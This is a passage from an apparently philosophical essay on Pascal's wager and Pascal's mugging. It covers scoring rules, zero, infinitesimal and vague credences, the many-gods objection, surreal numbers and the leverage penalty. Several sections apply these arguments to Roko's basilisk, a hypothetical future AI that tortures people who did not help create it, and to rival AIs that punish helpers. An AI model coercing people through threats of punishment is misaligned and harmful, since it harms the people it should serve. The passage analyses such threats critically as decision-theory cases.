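The infinite penalty in the last row looks rather like hell in Pascal's table, but it comes from the choice of scoring rule. Someone who says "zero" and is wrong gets a score that no later successes can repair. A believer who says "certain" and is wrong gets the same infinite penalty, so the rule penalises overconfidence on either side. Under the Brier rule, the penalty for a wrong "zero" is 1, barely more than the 0.998 for a wrong "1 in 1,000". Both rules encourage honesty, because a forecaster minimises her expected penalty by reporting her real credence, so one can grade forecasters well without an infinite penalty.

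Nobody can score a forecast until the result is known. We can score a forecast of a 20% chance of rain tomorrow by tomorrow evening, but we can never score one about an unverifiable punishment.

Thornley's phrase "accuracy-dominated" refers to an argument that doesn't depend on anyone finding out the result. The Brier penalties for the inconsistent credences of 0.6 and 0.6 add up to 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, whether the claim is true or false. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 total 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 in either case, so they are always closer to the truth. The first pair is therefore defective even if nobody ever settles the claim. But like the Dutch book, this is a defect of inconsistent credences. The pairs 0.001 and 0.999, and 0 and 1, don't have it, because no other pair has a lower total in both cases.

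So these penalties fall on people who are inconsistent or who are wrong about something that somebody eventually settles, and a consistent person can't incur them by doubting a claim that nobody ever settles. If the threat is real, the doubter will suffer because of the punisher, not because of probability theory. Counting that suffering as a penalty for bad reasoning requires assuming that the threat is real.

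The penalties also don't determine how to act on a small credence. *What Bayesianism taught me* advises people to act exactly as confident as they are and never to treat near-certainty as certainty, but even this strict advice doesn't require giving in to every remote possibility. Cold Takes' *The Bayesian Mindset* presents decision-making based entirely on probabilities and values as an unrealistic ideal that people can try to approximate. It gives the example of travel insurance that costs 10 dollars and has a 1% chance of being used to recover a 500-dollar air fare, which makes it worth about 5 dollars. The traveller can take the 1% seriously and still decline the insurance. A tiny credence becomes a reason to give in only when combined with an enormous stake and the rule to maximise expected utility, and a doubter can avoid both Dutch books and bad scores without accepting the stake or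 the rule.

### Defending a credence of zero

Some philosophers think a person can reasonably assign a probability of zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a strict atheist might argue that the idea of an all-knowing, all-powerful and perfectly good being contradicts itself. If so, Cromwell's rule allows a credence of zero. But the atheist would have to be certain of the argument. Hájek and Jackson compare the question with Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. The conjecture is either necessarily true or necessarily false, but people shouldn't give it a credence of 0 or 1 because nobody has proved or disproved it.

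This defence works less well against an AI. The idea of a perfect being may contain a hidden contradiction, but the idea of a computer program that hurts people for a bad reason has no obvious one. The doubter would need to show that such a program is impossible, and arguments about its incentives don't do that.

Another defence is that rationality requires only consistency. The rules of probability allow credences of 0 and 1, so on this view the strict atheist has done nothing wrong. The usual reply is that a person can be consistent and still dogmatic. Many philosophers therefore add a requirement called regularity, under which only impossible things should have a probability of zero.

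Hájek and Jackson use a radium atom to show a problem with regularity. The atom could decay at exactly noon, but it could also decay at any of uncountably many other instants, and on the standard theory each of them has a probability of zero. A credence of zero therefore doesn't always mean that something is impossible. This is a good objection to regularity as a universal rule, but it doesn't help the doubter much. The chance that the atom will decay between noon and one minute past is above zero, because that period contains a range of instants. The claim that some future AI will punish people who did not help it likewise covers a wide range of possible AIs, goals and dates.

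A doubter might assign an infinitesimal credence, which is greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. In *Pascal's Wager Is A Possible Bet (But Not A Very Good One)*, the philosopher Graham Oppy includes this among the positions open to reasonable atheists. Whether it defeats Pascal's argument depends on how the infinitesimal compares with the infinite reward. If the credence is 1/ω and the reward is ω, where ω is an infinite number, their product is only 1. An infinitesimal credence always works against a mugger with a finite stake, because multiplying it by any finite number gives another infinitesimal.

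But an infinitesimal credence is almost as hard to raise with evidence as a credence of zero. Evidence a billion times more likely if the threat is real would multiply the credence by about a billion and still leave it infinitesimal. Lindley's astronauts would fail to persuade this doubter, just as they would fail to persuade one who said zero. Hájek and Jackson also mention doubts about whether people can have infinitesimal credences.

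### Having no credence

The doubter could also refuse to give any number. Pascal himself says that reason can decide nothing about God's existence, and if so, it is hard to see where a probability would come from. Oppy argues that if reason really contributed nothing, no value between 0 and 1 would be better than any other, and there would be nothing to put into the calculation. One couldn't rescue the wager by pointing out that nearly every value in that range favours belief, because this would treat the values as equally good, and reason would be silent about that too. (Oppy thinks Pascal meant something weaker, namely that no purely theoretical argument should persuade an unbeliever.)

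Masrani, who works on machine learning, defends a general version of this position. He says that no law of nature requires people to represent each belief by a single number, and that Dutch book arguments no longer apply if they don't. He bases this on Cox's theorem, which derives the rules of probability from a few assumptions about degrees of belief. Dutch book arguments don't need that theorem, but they assume that a person has a price at which she would take either side of a bet. Someone who would pay 0.30 for a bet but sell it for no less than 0.70 has no such price, so the bookmaker in the earlier example can't force a loss on her.

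Critics reply that this argument would also rule out ordinary probability estimates. Masrani quotes two of them in *A response to the EA forum (part 2/4)*. Max Daniel says that, by the same reasoning, he couldn't estimate how many guests will come to his Christmas party, and Thornley says that we couldn't assign a probability of 1/6 to one face of a fair die. These are good objections to abandoning credences altogether, but they don't show that every claim needs one. A die has six known faces and a host can remember earlier parties, while threat hypotheses have no comparable record.

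If the doubter has no credence in the threat, the expected utility of refusing is undefined, so Pascal's main argument does not apply. His opening argument, from superdominance, is unaffected because it uses no probabilities, but it works only if complying costs nothing, and the mugger wants money. The doubter has avoided the conclusion that she must pay, but she can no longer use expected utility theory to decide what to do, so she needs some other reason to refuse.

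### Vague credences

A doubter who can't give a single probability may still be able to give a range. Most people couldn't say whether the chance of getting the asking price for their house is 0.637, but they might say that it is at least one half. Hájek (2000), in *Objecting vaguely to Pascal's wager*, considers people whose credence in God is vague over a range that includes zero, such as 0 to 1/100. Pascal's conclusion is supposed to follow for every credence above zero, but not at zero. If unbelief is more pleasant in a world without God, a credence of zero favours unbelief and every other credence in the range favours belief. Hájek concludes that rationality doesn't require such a person to believe.

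In *Do Vague Probabilities Really Scotch Pascal's Wager?*, Duncan (2003) gives the first of two replies, that a probability range starting at zero is dogmatic. Suppose a person's probability that God exists ranges from zero to 1/100, and she hears a voice from the sky that is 1,000 times more likely if God exists. The top of her range rises to about 91%, but the bottom stays at zero. Duncan, who isn't a believer, says that a booming voice followed by the parting of a sea, with plenty of witnesses and cameras, might well change his mind, and he doesn't want a credence that would prevent this.

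His second reply is that even a person with a vague credence needs some way to choose. His example is two free lottery tickets. Ticket A pays 3,000 dollars with a probability somewhere between 0 and 2/3, so its expected value is between 0 and 2,000 dollars. Ticket B pays 5,997 dollars with a probability between 1/3 and 1, so its expected value is between 1,999 and 5,997 dollars. Under a rule that Hájek proposes in a footnote, one option is better only if its whole range lies above the other's. These ranges overlap by a dollar, so neither ticket is better under the rule, although anyone would take B.

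Duncan suggests using the standard rules for choosing without probabilities, and applying them to the expected values. Two of these favour belief in Pascal's case: minimising the greatest possible regret, and averaging the best and worst possibilities. A third, which he calls maximin, is to choose the option whose worst expected value is highest. If God punishes unbelievers infinitely, maximin also favours belief, and only a credence of exactly zero escapes. If the punishment is finite, maximin permits unbelief only when

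top of the range ≤ cost of complying for nothing ÷ cost of the punishment

If the punishment is 1,000 times worse than a wasted life of piety, the top of the probability range must be no higher than 1 in 1,000.

A defender of Pascal can answer Hájek by denying that the range of credences can include zero. *Pascal's Wager and Imprecise Probability* (Rinard 2018) considers a credence that is vague between 0 and 1/100 but excludes both ends. Every credence in that range gives belief an infinite expected utility, so Pascal's conclusion follows again.

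The mugger threatens only a finite loss. Suppose that paying him costs 1 unit and that he threatens a loss of a billion. At a credence of 1 in 1,000, refusing has an expected loss of a million units, so the victim should pay. At 1 in a trillion, the expected loss is 0.001 units, so she should refuse. Rinard's range includes both credences, and however large a finite loss the mugger threatens, it also includes credences small enough to make refusing the better choice. A victim with a vague credence can therefore be free to refuse without saying that the probability is zero. But if she follows maximin, she has to calculate as though her credence were at the top of the range, 1 in 100. Refusing then has an expected loss of 10 million units, so she should pay.

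## Do the standard objections to Pascal also defeat threats from an AI?

A doubter who gives a threat some credence can still object that it has rivals. In 1746 the French philosopher Denis Diderot said of Pascal's wager, "An Imam could reason just as well this way." Pascal's table has one column for God, presumably the Catholic God, and one for no God. If reason can't settle the question, as Pascal says, the table should have columns for other gods too, and the same reasoning would recommend believing in each of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers generally consider this many-gods objection the most important one to Pascal's table.

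Later critics added to the list. J. L. Mackie wrote that salvation might be found only in the church of the Anabaptists, the Mormons, the Sunni Muslims or the worshippers of Kali or Odin. Cargile showed how easy it is to invent more gods. For every real number x, there could be a God who prefers contemplating x to doing anything else.

Notes to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry point out that a rival god is a problem for Pascal only if that god also offers an infinite reward, since otherwise Pascal's God outweighs him. They exclude Kali and Odin for this reason. The gods' demands must also conflict. If God saves anyone whose beliefs are roughly right, people don't need to know details such as his favourite number.

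Jordan replies that even when the gods' demands conflict, it may be better to pick one god and hope than to pick none, just as a donkey between two equal piles of hay should eat one instead of starving. But an infinite reward might come from something other than a god, such as a machine that gives everyone endless pleasure whatever they believe. Michael Martin also imagines a "perverse master" who punishes people who wager for him and rewards those who don't. If such a god is possible, joining some religion is no longer obviously safer than joining none.

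### Rival AIs

It is easy to imagine a machine like Martin's perverse master. A future AI might punish people for having helped to create the basilisk because the two are competitors. Roko's AI was supposed to have the goal of existing sooner, but an AI from a different laboratory could have the same goal, and money given to one project may delay another. A frightened donor would then have to choose which laboratory to fund, much as Mackie's believer has to choose a church.

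An AI might also punish people for giving in to threats, to discourage such threats. At least one person, LaSota, expected hostile AIs to torture people for trying to save the world.

Yudkowsky suggested a milder possibility in his 2010 reply to Roko, which LessWrong reproduces. He thought a friendly AI would probably "cancel out the impact of anyone motivated by true rather than imagined blackmail", so that no superintelligence would have a reason to try it. The friendly AI wouldn't threaten the victim, but would ensure that the blackmailer gained nothing even if everyone gave in. This is a reason to give the basilisk a lower credence, but it doesn't add a second punishment to set against the first. It assumes that the friendly AI can undo what the donor did, which nobody could do if the basilisk were the only powerful AI.

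An AI that punished the basilisk's helpers would face the same obstacles as the basilisk. These obstacles make both threats less likely, but they don't show that the two are equally likely.

### Do opposite threats cancel?

Suppose that the basilisk would punish refusers infinitely and an opposed AI would punish helpers infinitely. If the doubter gives both AIs a credence above zero, helping and refusing each have an expected utility of −∞. The difference between these utilities, −∞ − (−∞), is undefined rather than zero, so the threats do not cancel. It is still undefined if she thinks the basilisk is a million times more likely than its opponent.

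Chen and Rubio (2020), in *Surreal Decisions*, illustrate the problem with coins that bring an infinite gain on heads and an infinite loss on tails. Anyone would prefer a coin that lands heads 90% of the time to one that lands heads 10% of the time, but both bets have an expected utility of ∞ − ∞, so the standard theory can't rank them. The many-gods objection therefore stops the argument from an infinite threat because maximising expected utility can no longer settle the choice, but it doesn't show that the doubter should refuse.

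Finite threats differ because the sums have definite values. Suppose each AI threatens a loss of 10^20 units, and the doubter thinks the basilisk is very slightly more likely.

| | Basilisk (credence 1.1 in a trillion) | Opposed AI (credence 1.0 in a trillion) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help the basilisk | 0 | 10^20 | 100 million |
| Refuse | 10^20 | 0 | 110 million |

Refusing has the larger expected loss by 10 million (10^7) units, so she should help if the burden of helping is smaller than that. If the two credences were swapped, helping would have the larger expected loss by the same amount, and she should refuse. Her choice depends on a difference of one part in 10 trillion between two numbers that nobody knows how to estimate.

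If the loss from helping is only 5 units, the threats come close enough to cancelling only when the credences differ by less than 5 in 10^20. Credences of about 1 in a trillion must then match to within 1 part in 20 million, and a larger stake requires a closer match.

Some readers of *Pascal's Mugging* argued in the comments that the opposing possibilities could balance exactly. One wrote that typing "QWERTYUIOP" might cause enormous suffering outside our simulated world, but people type it anyway because they have no reason to think it more likely to cause that suffering than to prevent it. Someone replied that the mugger's threat does make a difference, because people keep their word more often than chance would predict. Others objected that a man who begins with an outrageous claim to get money can't be trusted, and that facts about human honesty may not apply to beings from outside the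 Matrix.

These objections weaken the connection between paying and saving lives but don't remove it. As another commenter noted, the mugger has no obvious reason to torture people only if he *does* get the money. The threat and its opposite therefore don't seem equally likely, and with 3^^^^3 lives at stake, even a slight difference in probability is enough to favor paying.

The basilisk has sent nobody a message, so there is less to make the probabilities on the two sides unequal. Still, Roko gave a reason why an AI might punish refusers, which makes exact equality hard to defend unless the other side has an equally good reason. A simplicity prior doesn't help much either, because it makes one hypothesis twice as probable as another if its description is one bit shorter. With credences of 1 in a trillion and 1 in 2 trillion, the expected losses in the table would differ by 50 million units.

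A doubter can have no idea which AI is more likely without giving both exactly the same credence. If she does assign credences, they will almost certainly differ.

### Ranking the rivals

Defenders of Pascal also need to rank possible punishers, so the doubter can use their methods. Schlesinger proposed that when several options have infinite expected utility, we should choose the one most likely to bring the reward. This helps only if we can tell which god is most likely to exist.

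Jordan would dismiss outlandish gods because they have "no backing of tradition". James Franklin argues more narrowly that Pascal was writing for men of the world in Paris in 1660, who took only Catholicism and atheism seriously. Paul Saka replies that such people knew about Judaism, Islam, several kinds of Protestantism and the pagan religions of Greece and Rome, and could easily have imagined others.

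The basilisk is better known than rivals such as an AI that punishes its helpers, but its fame is a weak reason to think it likelier. A religious tradition can be evidence for a god because the god, if he exists, may have started it by revealing himself, whereas a future AI can't have caused Roko to write his post. The story's fame might still affect what people build, or how an AI that learned from human writing behaves.

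When several scientific theories fit the evidence, people prefer the simplest one, and Lycan and Schlesinger apply the same rule to gods. They argue that an "absolutely perfect" God is simpler than his rivals because his perfection implies all his other traditional attributes, whereas a god obsessed with a particular number needs further explanation. No possible AI has this advantage, because anyone describing it still has to specify its goals, its decision theory and the people it will punish. An AI that punishes those who helped is about as simple as one that punishes those who did not help, and an AI that punishes nobody is simpler than either.

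Paul Bartha treats the wager as a series of decisions. After each round, a person raises or lowers her probability for each god in proportion to how good a choice that god seemed, and a reasonable set of probabilities is one that this process leaves unchanged. Some sets that support Pascal pass this test. Applying it to AIs would require knowing what each possible AI would do to its helpers and opponents, which is in dispute. The process would also make a threat more probable because obeying it looked like a good choice, which is a strange way to predict what a machine will do.

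### Tossing a coin for God

According to the mixed-strategy objection, Pascal's conclusion doesn't follow even if we accept his decision table, a credence above zero that God exists, and the rule to maximise expected utility. Hájek (2003) makes this argument in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, developing points by Richard Jeffrey and Antony Duff.

Suppose a person tosses a fair coin and wagers for God only if it lands heads. The expected utility of this plan is

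1/2 × ∞ + 1/2 × (a finite number) = ∞

which is the same as for wagering for God outright. She could also wager for God only if a die lands on 6, if her lottery ticket wins, or if she sees a meteor pass through a mountain by quantum tunnelling. Each plan has some chance of leading her to God, and multiplying infinity by that chance still gives infinity.

She doesn't need a coin either. If she ignores Pascal and goes for a hamburger, there is some chance she will end up believing in God anyway, so getting the hamburger also has infinite expected utility. Hájek says the same of devil worship. Pascal's rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility, but here every act has the same expected utility.

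**Tossing again.** Bradley Monton replies that if the coin lands tails, the person is back where she started. If tossing it was reasonable the first time, it is reasonable again, and she will get heads sooner or later. Robertson answers that she could use dice with more and more sides. If she wagers for God only on a 1, and rolls a 4-sided die, then a 9-sided die, then a 16-sided die and so on, the chance that she never gets a 1 is

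3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × … = 1/2

Easwaran and Monton then proved that she would be certain to get a 1 if she could roll at uncountably many moments. They admit that nobody could physically do this, but they think she should do what an idealised version of herself would eventually do.

Hájek has a simpler answer to the suggestion that she should toss again. Even after tails, she still has a chance of finding God some other way, so on Pascal's arithmetic her expected utility remains infinite and she doesn't need another toss.

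Schlesinger's rule would also exclude the coin toss, because wagering for God outright gives a better chance of heaven. Roy Sorensen calls the rule ad hoc, though Bartha has tried to give it a firmer basis by comparing ratios of utilities. Hájek finds the rule plausible at first sight but points out that Pascal never uses it, so adding it produces a different argument. Jackson and Rogers call the objection "structural, but not substantive". They give cases where it is clearly rational to prefer one infinite good to another, and conclude that we should change how we compare infinite prospects.

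Someone who accepted Pascal's payoff table would be foolish to treat having lunch and going to church as equally good routes to heaven. But this is a reason to replace Pascal's arithmetic, and it doesn't show that his original argument was valid.

The coin-toss objection is weaker when the threat is an infinite punishment and there is no reward. If complying is certain to avoid the punishment, it has a finite expected utility, while refusing has an expected utility of −∞. Tossing a coin to decide also has an expected utility of −∞, so complying is still best. To restore the tie, the doubter has to add that she might stop complying, or that complying might not satisfy the punisher. Any chance of either gives complying an expected utility of −∞ too.

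### Repairing infinity

Hájek describes four ways to make the wager valid. In each, heaven still outweighs everything on earth, but a larger chance of heaven is worth more than a smaller one.

- **Surreal numbers.** The mathematician John Conway built a number system in which each number lies between two sets of earlier ones. The first infinite number, ω, comes after 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. It obeys the usual rules of arithmetic, so ω/2 is smaller than ω, and ω − ω is 0. If heaven is worth ω and God's existence has a credence of 1/10, wagering for God is worth about ω/10 and tossing the coin about ω/20.
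- **Two kinds of value.** One can give each act a score for heavenly value and another for earthly value, and compare the earthly scores only if the heavenly ones tie. Dictionaries order two-letter words in the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match.
- **Long-run averages.** Hájek compares drinking coffee forever, at 1 unit of pleasure per unit of time, with drinking cognac forever, at 2 units. Both totals are infinite, but the averages are 1 and 2. If heaven provides 1 unit per unit of time forever, it has an average of 1, while any finite earthly life followed by nothing has an average of 0.
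- **A large finite reward.** Take everyone, past or future, who gives God's existence a credence above zero (and not infinitesimal), and find the lowest credence among them. Heaven needs to be only good enough that this person should wager for God, and then everyone else in the group should too.

Hájek doubts that any of these would satisfy Pascal, who wrote that adding one to infinity changes nothing and, on Hájek's reading, considered salvation the best possible thing. But a heaven worth ω is worse than one worth ω + 1, and a heaven with an average of 1 is worse than one with an average of 2. If neither adding to infinity nor halving it makes a difference, then deciding by coin toss whether to believe is as good as believing, but if both make a difference, something could be better than heaven.

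Later work has eased this dilemma. The encyclopedia's notes cite a 2012 version by Hájek in which salvation is worth ∞ and damnation −∞. A coin toss between the two then has an undefined expected utility, so it no longer ties with wagering for God. Chen and Rubio also doubt that salvation with an apple is no better than salvation without one.

People who make threats have no such doctrine to protect. A mugger doesn't need to claim that his punishment is the worst possible, so he can use any of these repairs without giving anything up.

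Surreal numbers also let us compare the rival gods in the many-gods objection. In Chen and Rubio's example, Zeus rewards his own followers and damns everyone else, Athena rewards everybody, and Apollo rewards atheists and damns everyone else. An ordinary life is worth 100.

| | Zeus | Athena | Apollo | No god | Expected utility with credences 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 | Expected utility with credences 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.5 |
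|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow Zeus | ω | ω | −ω | 100 | 0.7ω + 10 | 0.1ω + 50 |
| Follow Athena or Apollo | −ω | ω | −ω | 100 | −0.3ω + 10 | −0.1ω + 50 |
| Follow no god | −ω | ω | ω | 100 | −0.1ω + 10 | 0.3ω + 50 |

One should follow Zeus under the first set of credences and be an atheist under the second. The calculation works, but its result depends on how likely each god is, and therefore on the evidence. Chen and Rubio conclude that Pascal's wager is not "an end run around the evidence".

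Surreal numbers also allow a new kind of mugging, because some infinite numbers are infinitely larger than others. Chen and Rubio give an example in which Apollo offers atheists a reward of a higher order than anything the other gods can give or take away. Atheism is then the best choice even with the first set of credences, in which Zeus is five times as likely as Apollo. A mugger who offered an infinite reward could likewise respond to a rival by naming a larger infinity. To resist him, the doubter would need an infinitesimal credence small enough to offset the reward. Against a reward of ω, a credence of 1/ω is small enough, but 1/√ω is not, because the expected value is then √ω, which is still infinite.

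### Pascal's Revenge

The mixed-strategy objection can also cause trouble for people who reject Pascal's premises. Suppose a critic thinks there is only a 1 in a billion chance that the premises are all true. If they are true, every act has infinite expected utility, and a billionth of infinity is still infinity, so every act has infinite expected utility for the critic too. If she also gives some credence to an infinite punishment, her sums become ∞ − ∞, and she can't compare any two acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing later work by Hájek, suggests the name "Pascal's Revenge" for this.

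Someone who thinks that a future AI might provide endless happiness or endless torture has the same problem before anybody threatens her. The 3^^^^3 deaths that Yudkowsky's mugger threatens would add only a finite amount to an expected value that was already infinite or undefined, so they would give her no reason to pay. But on the same calculation, she would have no reason to get out of the way of a bus.

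Surreal numbers would let the critic compare acts again, but a 1 in a billion chance of a reward worth ω would be worth a billionth of ω, which exceeds every finite good. She would therefore have to arrange her whole life around improving her chance of an infinite reward, however slightly. Chen and Rubio describe a woman named Theresa who has a credence of 0.6 in Odin and 0.4 in Ra, each of whom offers his followers an afterlife worth ω. No amount of money could persuade her to switch to Ra, because following Odin is worth 0.2ω more. The critic could end up in Theresa's position even if she thought both gods were almost certainly imaginary. To avoid this, she has to deny that anything could be infinitely good or bad, give such outcomes a credence of zero or a small enough infinitesimal, or stop maximising expected utility.

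### Finite threats

Pascal's mugging avoids the mixed-strategy objection because its stake is finite. Suppose the victim thinks there is a 1 in a trillion chance that the threat is real, the threatened loss is 10^20 units, and paying costs 5 units.

| | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Pay | 5 |
| Toss a coin | 50,000,002.5 |
| Refuse | 100,000,000 |

The coin is much worse than paying, and a hamburger would be worse still, unless eating it somehow made her likely to pay. Hájek calls it ironic that a large enough finite reward can make wagering for God rationally required when an infinite one does not. The same is true of the popular version of the basilisk if its punishment is finite. (A chance device can still be useful against a blackmailer who adjusts his threats to how often people give in, but that is because it changes his incentives.)

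Possible punishers or benefactors who treat everyone alike also don't affect the choice when the stakes are finite. An infinite reward for everybody would make both rows of Pascal's table infinite, so the table would no longer favor belief. But an AI that gave everybody the same finite reward, or killed everybody whether or not they had helped, would add the same amount to both rows and leave the difference unchanged.

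The many-gods objection does apply to finite threats, though it is weaker than people often suppose. If p is the credence in the basilisk, r the credence in an AI that would punish its helpers equally badly, and S the size of the punishment, helping is worthwhile only when

(p − r) × S > the cost of helping

With no rival, r is 0, and any positive p justifies helping if S is large enough. With a rival, p must also be greater than r, however large S is. Someone who wants a donation therefore has to give a reason to think the basilisk is likelier than the AIs that would punish the donor. The mugger has at least made a threat, which is slight evidence that he will carry it out. With the basilisk, the donor can only guess at the motives of machines that don't exist. But if she thinks p is even slightly greater than r, a large enough S still justifies helping.

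Some moral objections to Pascal are stronger against the basilisk. Terence Penelhum argued that it is immoral for God to condemn honest unbelievers, and that anyone who wagers for such a God becomes complicit in his plan. Quinn replied that God does nothing wrong by giving believers more than they deserve, as long as he treats unbelievers justly. That defense fails for an AI that tortures people for not sending it money, and Roko himself called its punishments unjust. A donor would also be more complicit than someone who wagers for God, because her money would help bring the torturer into existence.

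## Can the threat be given a probability low enough to make it harmless?

A doubter facing a finite threat would not need to appeal to a rival punisher if her credence in the threat fell fast enough as the threat grew. Let f(N) be her credence that a stranger will harm N people unless she pays him. The expected harm from refusing is N × f(N), which is at most one person if f(N) is at most 1/N.

One argument for a low enough credence needs little more than the rule that the probabilities of incompatible possibilities can't add up to more than 1. *Pascal's mugging and Bayes*, a forum post, assumes that a larger N is never more probable than a smaller one. The credences must then shrink faster than 1/N, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. According to the post, a request for money can raise the credence only by a limited factor, perhaps a few billion. Anyone whose credence falls too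 slowly should therefore also give money to strangers who have made no threat.

The argument for a credence below 1/N in a threat of size N assumes that larger numbers are never more probable than smaller ones. But a simplicity prior makes 3^^^^3, which has a short description, more probable than most of the numbers below it. The probabilities still sum to less than 1 because very few numbers that large have short descriptions. To justify a credence below 1/N for every N, the doubter needs another reason to think that a threat's size makes it less probable.

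### The leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson suggested such a probability in a comment on Yudkowsky's original post. Very few people can ever decide the fate of a vast number of others, so anyone who seems to be in that position should begin by doubting it. The resulting rule, called the leverage penalty, sets the prior probability of being able to affect 10^n people at about 1 in 10^n. The expected number of people affected is then about one, however large n is, so the mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number.

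*Pascal's Muggle* supports the rule with a counting argument. Suppose at most 10 people can share responsibility for an event, and at most 10 events can determine any one person's fate. Each person's fate then depends on at most 10 × 10 = 100 people, so a world of X people has at most 100X links between someone who decides and someone affected. A person who decides the fate of all X people accounts for X of these links, so there can be at most 100 such people. A randomly chosen person has at most a 100/X chance of being one of them, so the expected number of people she affects in this way is at most 100/X × X = 100.

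The argument concerns a person's place in the world as well as her power. A bystander who overhears the mugger cannot affect anyone herself, but people standing beside someone with as much power as the victim would have are also extremely rare, so she should be just as doubtful. If the argument concerned power alone, she would be free to believe the mugger while his victim was not.

Yudkowsky saw a serious problem with the penalty. In his story, a mugger offers to save a googolplex of lives for five dollars, and the victim refuses because she gives this a prior of 1 in a googolplex. The mugger then tears open the sky, and people in the next street start screaming. She still refuses. To overcome her prior, she would need about a googol (10^100) bits of evidence. Yudkowsky estimates that her eyes send her brain about a million bits a second, which comes to only about 3 × 10^15 bits in a century.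 It would always be more likely that her neurons had rearranged themselves by chance to fake the evidence. She can believe that the mugger runs the universe, but not that he will save a googolplex of people. (A Muggle, in the Harry Potter novels, is a person without magic.)

Her prior is above zero, so it follows Cromwell's rule, but no evidence she could receive would change her mind. The same problem can arise without a mugger. A few days later in the story, a physicist finds simple equations that fit all the telescope data on dark energy and imply that our descendants could use it to create a googolplex of people. People alive today could prevent this by wiping themselves out, which would give them enormous leverage, so the victim rejects the equations however well they fit.

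Yudkowsky's repair lets the victim keep her prior and still respond to what she sees. Suppose the mugger offers to save 3^^^3 people, and the hole in the sky is a billion times more likely if he is telling the truth. Her credence rises from 1/3^^^3 to a billion/3^^^3. That is still almost nothing, but multiplied by 3^^^3 lives it gives an expected billion lives saved for five dollars, so she pays. An offer of 3^^^4 lives would lead to the same answer, because the size of the offer cancels out and only the strength of the evidence matters.

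Before the sky opens, however, this calculation gives an expected one life for five dollars, which is already a bargain. Yudkowsky imagines the victim haggling down to a penny for 3^^^3/500 lives. She assigns a probability of 500/3^^^3 to saving them, so she saves one life, on average, for a penny. There is also a hypothesis for each possible number of people, and if each contributes one expected life, the total is infinite.

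He therefore adds the ordinary penalty for complexity. If the mugger's story takes a million bits to describe, as in the earlier illustration, the expected number of lives falls from 1 to about 10^−301,030, and the victim need not pay her penny. Evidence of a billion to one would no longer persuade her to pay, but human senses can at least take in the million bits of evidence needed to offset the penalty.

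Yudkowsky is still uneasy about someone who hands over five dollars while claiming to be almost certain that it will do no good. He says that if he saw a hole open in the sky, he would conclude that his prior was wrong. A person with good judgment who gives a claim a probability of 1 in 10^100 should practically never meet evidence of 10 billion to 1 in its favour. If she does, she should recheck both the evidence and the prior. His imaginary mugger replies that if seeing the hole would change his mind, he must already believe the story enough to pay. Yudkowsky admits that refusing is logically incoherent, but says that nobody has the computing power to work out everything their beliefs imply. He says the mugger has to produce the evidence and can't just ask him to imagine it.

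This is reasonable advice for people, but Yudkowsky admitted he couldn't specify it precisely enough for an AI. He called the combined penalty the best idea he had and described the problem as "wide-open".

Steven Kaas argues in *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* (2013) that the leverage penalty depends on a disputed theory about how to reason from one's own place in the world. Suppose the victim thinks there is a 1 in a billion chance that the theory is wrong and that only simplicity matters. The earlier threat to 3^^4 people took 1,000,050 bits to describe and had a simplicity prior of about 10^−301,045, so her credence in it is at least a billionth of that, or about 10^−301,054. Multiplying that by 3^^4 still gives a number with about 3.6 trillion digits. When she averages the two priors, the more generous one determines the result, even if she thinks it is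 almost certainly mistaken.

Yudkowsky partly answers this by arguing that people can't raise the probability of every strange claim just because they sometimes make mistakes, since the total would exceed 1. But a simplicity prior gives 3^^4 a probability far higher than 1/3^^4 without the total exceeding 1. Kaas also argues that a probability has to come from a model of the world, and that people can't choose a probability just because it leads to sensible decisions. Hanson tries to provide such a model with his counting argument, so Kaas's criticism applies mainly to people who adopt the penalty without that argument.

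The leverage penalty was designed for threats to other people. It does not apply to the basilisk, which threatens the donor herself, because it is not unusual for a person's choices to affect her own future. It does not apply to Bostrom's mugger either, since he offers the extra days of happiness to Pascal himself.

One could extend the penalty by counting years of life instead of people. If the punishment lasted 10^n years, nearly all the years of the donor's existence would come after her decision, so the chance that a randomly chosen year is one in which she can still affect the outcome would be roughly 1 in 10^n. This also works for a punishment divided among many copies of her, but not for a short, unimaginably painful one, because greater pain adds no years.

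Yudkowsky's main objection to the penalty is that it sets a prior so low that even seeing the sky open couldn't overcome it. This matters less here, because the basilisk's victim will never see such evidence. And unlike the mugger, who claims powers from outside the universe, Roko's AI would have to carry out the punishment with the resources of this one. Yudkowsky uses a round figure of 10^80 centuries of life for what the galaxies within reach could support. If the punishment can't exceed that, the victim needs a low credence in the threat, but not one that keeps falling as the threatened punishment grows.

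### Shrinking a rough estimate

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, came to the problem by asking how far donors should trust a rough calculation of how much good their money will do. In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), he compares a restaurant that has three reviews averaging 5 stars with one that has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second rating more. BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers, allows for the number of reviews by treating each beer as if it had ten extra reviews at the site's average of 3.66. A beer with three 5-star reviews then scores (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66) ÷ 13 = 3.97, and one with a hundred scores (100 × 5 + 10 × 3.66) ÷ 110 = 4.88.

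For charities, Karnofsky used a formula worked out by Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. It assumes that the values of possible actions follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and that errors in estimating them do too. The adjusted value is an average of the prior mean and the new estimate, each weighted by 1 divided by its variance. (Variance measures spread, and is the square of the standard deviation.) If the prior has mean 0 and variance 1, and the estimate is X with error variance s², the result is

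(0 × 1 + X × 1/s²) ÷ (1 + 1/s²) = X ÷ (1 + s²)

Karnofsky says the mugger's offer is so vague that its true value could easily be 0 or 2X. He therefore sets s equal to X, which gives X ÷ (1 + X²). The table compares this assumption about the error with two others.

| Estimate X | Adjusted value if s = 1 | If s = √X | If s = X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.91 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
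| 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 1.00 | 0.000001 |

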